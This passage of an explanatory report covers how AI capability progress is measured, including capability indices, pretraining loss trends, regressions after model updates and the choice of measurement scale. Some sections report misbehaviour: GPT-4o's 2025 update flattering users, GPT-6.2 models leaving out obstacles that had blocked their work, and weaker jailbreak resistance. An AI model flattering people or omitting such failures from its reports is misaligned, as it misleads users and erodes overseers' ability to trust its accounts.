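where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known results.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose a is 1 throughout, and an old model gets 73% on an easy test. The formula then puts its ability 1 unit above that test's difficulty. A new model gets 50% on a hard test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. A third model took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its ability is therefore 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, which makes the hard test 3 units harder. The new model is therefore 2 units ahead of the old one.

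The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each additional point multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor. A straight line on the ECI is therefore more like exponential growth in time horizons than like ordinary linear growth.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure:

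| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | It can differ between the two groups |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two that meet | It can change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
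| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | It rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | It rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, even if it forecasts less accurately. Epoch AI therefore tested how well each curve predicted later data, as Nagy and colleagues had done with Wright's law and Moore's law. For the ECI, it started with models released up to June 2024, then added one model at a time, refitting the curves at each step.

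They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. The measure they used counts large errors more heavily than small ones. If a curve predicts scores of 134 and 136 and the models get 137 and 140, the errors are 3 and 4, and the combined error is

√((3² + 4²) ÷ 2) ≈ 3.5

Separating reasoning models from other models worked best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only those that set a record, so the conclusion doesn't depend on tracking records, which can never fall.

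The reasoning split had an advantage over the other curves because its predictions used information about which later models were reasoning models. Several other curves with a rising rate did nearly as well, and Epoch couldn't determine exactly how fast progress had become. The comparison was also designed to look for a speed-up. Of the eight curves, only the two made of separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown, and none levels off.

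A straight line best predicted results on WeirdML, so Epoch found no speed-up there. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Progress may also have sped up without the data showing it, because there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use, so it is uncertain whether progress on other tasks sped up as much.

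### One industry trend, two company trends

The frontier combines the results of many companies, so a change of pace at one of them can look like a change in the whole industry. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, separates the ECI scores by company. The frontier's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, mostly because OpenAI's scores began to rise faster. They overtook the other companies' scores and for a while set the frontier. Anthropic's scores showed no such acceleration that year. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

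METR measured the later break using Anthropic's own version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR considers the cause uncertain, though AI assistance with research probably contributed much of the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this well.

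nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation: Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, and got the same boost a year later. If the whole industry had doubled its pace twice, the frontier would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once. This argument is good evidence against adding the two breaks together, but it can't show that they had the same cause.

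### OpenAI's pretraining loss

All these measures test finished models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how good they were before reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should track pretraining loss and use it when they agree on shared safety standards.

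Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The researcher repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. The loss would be −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, and zero if it gave every correct token 100%.

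OpenAI measured its models' loss on part of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the later model 47%. The percentages are geometric averages, which very low probabilities pull down sharply.

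The loss fell unevenly. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate.

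Progress was also uneven within the slow period. The 0.08 fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model.

### A backlog, an artefact or a lasting change?

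The size of the break is uncertain because it depends on a handful of models. Different ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times. People disagree more about what caused the break.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then OpenAI also had much more computing power than its last big pretraining run had used. On this view, the steep line after February 2026 is a backlog clearing, and the flat line before it was unusually slow.

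OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026, but Mowshowitz notes that their losses are similar. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought newer models back to the level OpenAI had already reached with GPT-4.5.

If the backlog explanation is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and about September 2026, when it reached 0.76. That is an average of 0.043 a year, twice METR's slow rate but little more than a quarter of its fast one. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The two explanations imply different times to reach that range, because falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at METR's fast rate and about seventeen at the long-run average.

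The measurement may also explain part of the break. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but mentions two weaknesses. OpenAI has admitted that it used only a small amount of text. It also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this.

Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to them can raise the loss per token even if the model is just as good. For example, if a passage has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 90. If a new system divides the same passage into 95 tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to about 0.95. An uncorrected change of this kind could have hidden real progress during the flat stretch around 2024. It couldn't by itself explain why the loss fell so quickly two years later.

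Ord has also objected that OpenAI measured the loss on code, and that recent models train on more code than older ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, and found that the choice of text made little difference to how loss related to ECI scores. This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the break, but OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the makers of those models did.

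Pretraining research may also have become faster, perhaps because AI now does some of it. The backlog seems more likely to account for most of the break so far, because it explains both the flat years and the timing of the fall. But both explanations could be true, and only the next few models can show whether the loss keeps falling at the new rate.

### Why loss and ability can change pace separately

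Anthropic responded to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which fits the idea that OpenAI had catching up to do. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

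Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the article that presented Anthropic's curve, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI were 130, 133 and 140. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the corresponding figures for four OpenAI models:

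| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed, while the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scored below both o1 and o3. Ivanov found a similar pattern among the models with public weights. When two of these models had equal loss, the newer one scored higher on the ECI, by 6.9 points for each year between their releases. That is about half the 13.3 points a year that the best of these models gained overall.

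The measures therefore changed pace at different times:

| Measure | Company | Change of pace | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | OpenAI | About 2 times as fast | Mid-to-late 2024 |
| ECI | Anthropic | About 2 times as fast | Late 2025 |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | 4 to 10 times as fast | Early 2026 |
| Pretraining loss | Anthropic | Somewhat faster, less clearly | 2026 |
| WeirdML index | All | None found | – |

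Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index has a break in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall so fast. This is surprising, because better prediction should make models more capable. Techkoll describes an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem step by step. Loss reflects only the first ability, while the indices reflect both, because models can write as much as they need.

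Suppose a capability index rises by 17 points a year. In the first year, better pretraining adds 2 points and better use of long answers adds 15. In the second, pretraining adds 12 and long answers add 5. The index rises in a straight line even though pretraining contributes six times as much in the second year. A company has limited computing power and research staff, so if it moves some of them from reinforcement learning to pretraining, gains from long answers would slow as gains from pretraining sped up.

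The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. Someone could test it by making models answer without writing any intermediate steps. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI models' scores on such a test should have stayed almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then risen quickly in 2026.

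## Do new AI models get worse at some things?

A capability index gives each model a single number, and that number can rise while the model loses some of its abilities. Suppose a company tests an old model and its replacement on the same 1,000 questions. The new model gets right 90 questions that the old one got wrong, but it fails 40 that the old one could answer:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
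|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

A new model can raise accuracy on a 1,000-question test from 80% to 85% and still fail 40 questions that the old model answered correctly. The two percentages don't show this, because they would be the same if the new model had gained 50 correct answers and lost none, or gained 200 and lost 150.

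Researchers call these losses negative flips, but they measure them in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by the total number of questions, which gives a negative flip rate of 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 40 ÷ 800, or 5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also calculates what share of the new model's errors are negative flips, which here is 40 ÷ 150, or about 27%. This share is better for comparing models of different strength, because a model that gets 98% of the questions right can't have lost more than 2% of them, however it was updated.

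### Why updates break things that worked

Improving one of a language model's skills can damage another, because training adjusts billions of internal numbers, many of which affect several skills at once. A programmer who breaks an accounting program can usually find the function responsible, but a language model has no separate function for each skill. If a saved question fails when developers rerun it after an update, they don't know which numbers to change back. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) gives this as a reason why ordinary regression testing doesn't carry over to neural networks.

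*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flips, where a new model does worse than the old one on a particular example, in many updates of open models. In some updates, more than 60% of examples flipped. Flips were most common when the new model was only slightly better. That makes sense, because if overall accuracy doesn't change, the new model must get one old answer wrong for each new one it gets right. The highest rates call for some caution, because when researchers score summaries on a continuous scale, even a tiny drop counts as a flip. A new model exactly as good as the old one could score lower on about half of the summaries.

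One remedy is to make the new model imitate the old one. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* defines the goal of an update as reaching the highest accuracy possible while keeping negative flips below a set limit. In practice, developers penalize the new model during training when it strays from the old one's answers, which is a form of distillation. A heavy penalty would also make the new model copy the old one's mistakes. Combining the predictions of several models reduces flips too, because their accidental errors partly cancel out, but the company then has to run all of them for every question. *MUSCLE* instead uses a small add-on to the new model. In an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method cut negative flips by about 40% on one test and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

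A company could also run both models and choose between their answers. If it always chose correctly, it would get 760 + 90 + 40 = 890 of the 1,000 questions above right, four percentage points more than with the new model alone. But it would have to know which model to trust on each question, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that reliably predicts negative flips across tasks and updates.

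*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of getting a model to decline questions it can't answer without also withholding answers it used to get right. The researchers kept a single model, let it either give its usual answer or decline, and used separate test images to decide how readily it should decline.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

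The best-known dispute about a model getting worse began in July 2023, when *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. GPT-3.5 had become much better at recognising prime numbers. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less intelligent.

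The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of capability. A chatbot acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which takes months for the largest models, so developers don't repeat it for an update. Cheaper training afterwards changes how the chatbot responds, and a chatbot may have an ability that it doesn't show in reply to a particular prompt.

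They also found flaws in the tests. The first test used only prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so the scores mostly reflected which answer each version tended to give. Both versions would have scored about 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as delivered. Chen and colleagues hadn't checked whether the programs were otherwise correct.

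Chen and colleagues later added non-primes to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, hardly better than guessing. They attribute much of the change to GPT-4 following instructions less often, including the instruction to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds, because a different prompt might have brought the skill back. But it made little practical difference to someone who kept sending the prompt that had worked in March and got worse answers in June.

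Some differences between versions are noise, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues also put the same questions to the same version twice, and reported disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A fall of 33 percentage points is far too large to be this kind of noise, but a negative flip rate of 4% might be noise. Researchers who count flips therefore need to make a model's answers repeatable first, or measure how often its answers to the same question differ.

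Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought people were probably noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. Complaints alone can't rule out that explanation. Several later cases are clearer because the companies investigated them and published their findings.

### Training for approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

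OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several scores at once. For this one it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. As an illustration, say that the existing scores give a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings have weight w, training favours flattery when

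5 + 9w > 8 + 4w

which is true for any w above 0.6. A little weight on users' approval does no harm in this example, and too much reverses the result.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. As with the bug that raised Bing's revenue, the company's measures improved while the product got worse. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also conceded that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

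### More correct answers and more false ones

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, also released in April 2025, was better than its predecessor o1 at mathematics and programming, but it made false statements more often. OpenAI published these results from PersonQA, its test of questions about people:

| Model | Correct answers | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |

OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, which raised both figures, and said it needed more research to understand the cause. Whether o3 was worse at this task depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a false one loses c points, then on 100 questions o1 scores 47 − 16c and o3 scores 59 − 33c. o1 scores higher when c is above 12/17, or about 0.7. A journalist checking facts about a stranger would surely set c higher than that.

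The loss didn't last long. Four months later, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and reported that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error.

### Faults outside the model

A service can also get worse while the model stays the same. In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had deteriorated. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic blamed three bugs in the systems that run its models. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, after engineers changed how they spread requests across servers. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token, which the model would normally have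 chosen.

These bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms for different people, so the early reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also denied the common suspicion that it sometimes lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had similar trouble in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three separate changes to the product caused it. One reduced how much reasoning the model did. Another, meant to make Claude respond sooner, deleted its earlier reasoning when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug repeated this deletion at every later turn, which made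 Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April, and it reset subscribers' usage limits.

None of the three changes affected the model's weights or the API, the connection other companies' programs use to reach the model. Claude Code's users were right that their tool had got worse, but someone who tested Claude through the API in those weeks would have found nothing wrong.

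### Routing to a cheaper model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT got worse for some people even though the strongest version of GPT-5 was better than the models before it. ChatGPT now used a router, a program that decides which model answers each question, so that a cheaper model could handle the easy ones. Imagine someone whose old model got 88% of questions right. If the new strong model gets 95% and the new cheap one 80%, this person gains only when the router picks the strong model for a large enough share of questions, s:

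80 + 15s > 88

This requires s to be above 53%. A smaller share is enough if the router reliably recognises hard questions, but GPT-5's router broke down for part of the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu, so unhappy users couldn't go back. After protests it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and it soon let people choose between fast answers and longer reasoning. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

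### Abilities removed on purpose

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, deliberately weakened one skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

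| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3, so this isn't a regression from one release to the next. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* claims "consistent gains in every domain", which is compatible with the removal if the comparison is with K3.

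The loss matters to security researchers who wanted the stronger version for legitimate work. Everyone else may benefit, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. But that benefit is probably small, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot's own figures.

### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

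An omission like this can do more harm than an obvious failure. A manager who asks for the year's total sales and isn't told that the December file was missing will probably trust the wrong number. OpenAI says additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) less well. It changed which high-risk requests they refuse, which only partly solved the problem, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The UK AI Security Institute examines more generally how people's ability to oversee AI could weaken as models become more capable, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

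Early users were mostly unhappy with Astra. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Altman admitted that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with". Even Mollick, whose rule is to assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use, called Astra very unstable and odd. He judged it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no clear progress, according to 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

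The same article says Astra came second on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Astra cost $4 per task, compared with $26.54 for Fable 5.2. First impressions are weak evidence, and some of these users may find better ways to work with Astra. But the index and the complaints can both be right, because solving a well-defined problem and guessing what someone meant by a vague request are different skills.

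### Why the frontier keeps rising

Most of these losses don't show up on a chart of the frontier. The chart plots the best score so far, which can't fall when a new model scores below an old one. Temporary faults rarely affect it either, because testers usually measure a model once and keep the score. And flattery doesn't lower a model's score on a mathematics or programming test.

An average also dilutes any loss that the benchmarks do pick up. If an index averages 20 benchmarks, and a new model gains 3 points on 19 of them but loses 20 points on the last, the index rises by

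(19 × 3 − 20) ÷ 20 = 1.85 points

instead of 3. The loss is severe for people who need that one skill, yet on the chart it looks like a slightly disappointing release.

Losses would stop progress at the frontier only if they were large, affected skills that the benchmarks measure, and occurred at every leading company for several releases in a row. None of the cases above comes close to that. Companies also have a strong reason to fix the losses that customers notice, and they fixed several of these within weeks.

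### People who can't keep the old model

An update can be much worse for existing users than the average suggests, because they have already chosen tasks the old model could do. A business might try the old model on all 1,000 questions and then use it only for the 800 it got right. If 40 of those 800 fail after the update, the business sees accuracy fall from 100% to 95%, while the developer correctly reports a rise from 80% to 85% across all 1,000.

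The 90 new correct answers are valuable too, but only after the business discovers them, and it doesn't know which 40 it has lost. At three minutes per answer, checking all 800 would take 40 hours. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that people come to trust a certain behaviour, and when it changes without their knowledge, the whole application they built on it starts to misbehave.

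If the old model is still available, the business can keep using it until it has tested the new one. AI companies often let developers request a dated version of a model, though they usually retire it eventually. Other model names refer to whatever version the company currently runs. A 2026 study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A business can avoid this problem by downloading a model with public weights.

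Users can quickly find out whether an update has broken something by keeping their own regression tests. If an update breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, rerunning 20 of them chosen at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and rerunning 100 raises the chance above 99%. A developer who has requested a dated version can then delay switching, but a ChatGPT subscriber whose old model is gone can only reword the question or try another company's model.

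## What does the vertical axis of a capability curve measure?

Someone who reruns 100 saved tasks after an update can count how many still work. Using those counts to measure the speed of progress is harder, because the same results can look like a slowdown on one scale and steady growth on another.

Suppose that three models, released a year apart, answer 50%, 73% and 88% of the questions on a test correctly. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 15. But a researcher could plot the log-odds instead, which are the natural logarithm of the number of right answers for each wrong one. If p is the share of right answers,

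log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The 50% model gives one right answer for each wrong one, the 73% model gives 2.7 and the 88% model gives 7.4, so their log-odds are 0, 1 and 2. On this scale, progress hasn't slowed at all. The table adds three earlier years and two later ones, still at one unit a year:

| Year | Log-odds | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
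| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

In percentage points, progress speeds up for the first half of the period and then slows almost to a stop, although the log-odds rise by the same amount every year.

Which scale is more useful depends on the job. The difference between 95% and 98% looks negligible at the top of the chart, and someone who asks a chatbot single questions will hardly notice it. But if a job has 20 steps and every one must succeed, raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 98% nearly doubles the share of jobs it finishes, from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 67% (0.98²⁰).

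### When a test runs out of room

An accuracy curve that keeps rising must eventually flatten, because a model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, however much it improves. Mistakes in the test can make the curve flatten below 100%. If the official answers to 4% of the questions are wrong, a perfect model will score about 96%. A flat line near the top is therefore a reason to find a harder test, not evidence that AI has stopped improving. A long flat line at 60% would be a much stronger sign that progress had stalled.

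METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has no maximum. But METR's task set has a longest task, and the estimates become imprecise as models approach it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. Those results add almost nothing to the estimate, which depends mostly on tasks that the model solves about half the time, and METR had few of these. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November 2026.

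Choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates.

### Why order is easier to trust than speed

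A harder test solves the ceiling problem, but researchers then have to decide how a gain on the new test compares with a gain on the old one. In *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis argues that nobody knows how to do this for AI. To measure speed, researchers need an interval scale, on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement. The Celsius scale is an interval scale for temperature, since the step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like these.

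Suppose that models released in three successive years score 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, and progress seems to speed up. Taking their square roots gives 1, 1.4 and 1.7, and it seems to slow down. All three versions put the models in the same order. Without a reason to prefer one of them, the data show that the models improved but not whether the pace changed.

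Lewis separates two links, one from a test score to the skill it measures and one from that skill to what people really care about. Even when these links are loose, scores rank test-takers fairly well. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better. Saying how much better would require both links to be almost as exact as a law of physics.

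The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The distances between its scores depend on Epoch AI's assumption that a model's chance of success follows the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, though the curve can be shifted or stretched for each one. Lewis accepts that using a different curve would change only the details. The more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If they start designing benchmarks differently, the index's trend may change even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

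Time horizons have a related problem. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread across powers of ten, so equal rises in a model's total score multiply its horizon by roughly the same factor. Lewis therefore regards the exponential curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the ECI as the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. METR's estimate rose from 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 720 for Opus 4.6. If hours were units of ability, that gain of 400 minutes would mean that one update added more ability than all previous AI progress.

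Lewis is right that "AI is improving exponentially" is a statement about a particular measure. But some claims about pace depend only on how the models rank. If an open model matches the score that the leading model reached five months earlier, it is five months behind on any scale that keeps the same ranking, because the gap is measured in calendar time, along the horizontal axis.

A sudden change of pace also remains when the scale changes. Suppose a score rises by 1 a year until it reaches 10, and by 2 a year after that. The square of a score y rises 2y times as fast as y, so when the score reaches 10, the rate of its square jumps from 2 × 10 × 1 = 20 a year to 2 × 10 × 2 = 40. The pace doubles on both scales, as it would on any smooth scale that keeps rising. A gradual speed-up, however, can become a straight line on a different scale.

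The tests themselves could still be flawed. Lewis suggests that the 2024 speed-up, which appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, could come from a shared measurement error.

### Can several imperfect measures agree?

The best reply to Lewis is that different measures have different faults, so if they all show a similar pace, the faults probably don't explain that pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons for several kinds of task, including science questions, self-driving and computer use. Each result was noisy, but together they suggested a trend similar to the one in software.

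Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, doesn't accept this reply. In a later comment quoted by Transformer, he objects that many of the other benchmarks also rely on guesses about how long the tasks would take people, that their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of them. If the benchmarks do share these flaws, the resulting errors won't cancel out.

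A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that nine measures of the pace each have a typical error of 30%. If the errors are unrelated, averaging reduces the error to 30% ÷ √9 = 10%. If every two errors have a correlation r, the error of the average is

30% × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ 9)

which is about 22% when r is 0.5. Nine measures with such closely related errors are worth less than two independent ones. Witkin's objection therefore greatly weakens the argument from agreement. Still, errors of that size could not make a stagnant technology look as if it were doubling its abilities every few months.

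### What an hour of human work is worth

Human working time is also a useful unit because it means something outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, proposed it because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. An employer knows what a day of an engineer's work costs but may not know what three more points on the ECI are worth. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that the unit also stays the same when old tests become too easy, so researchers can compare models that would never be given the same test.

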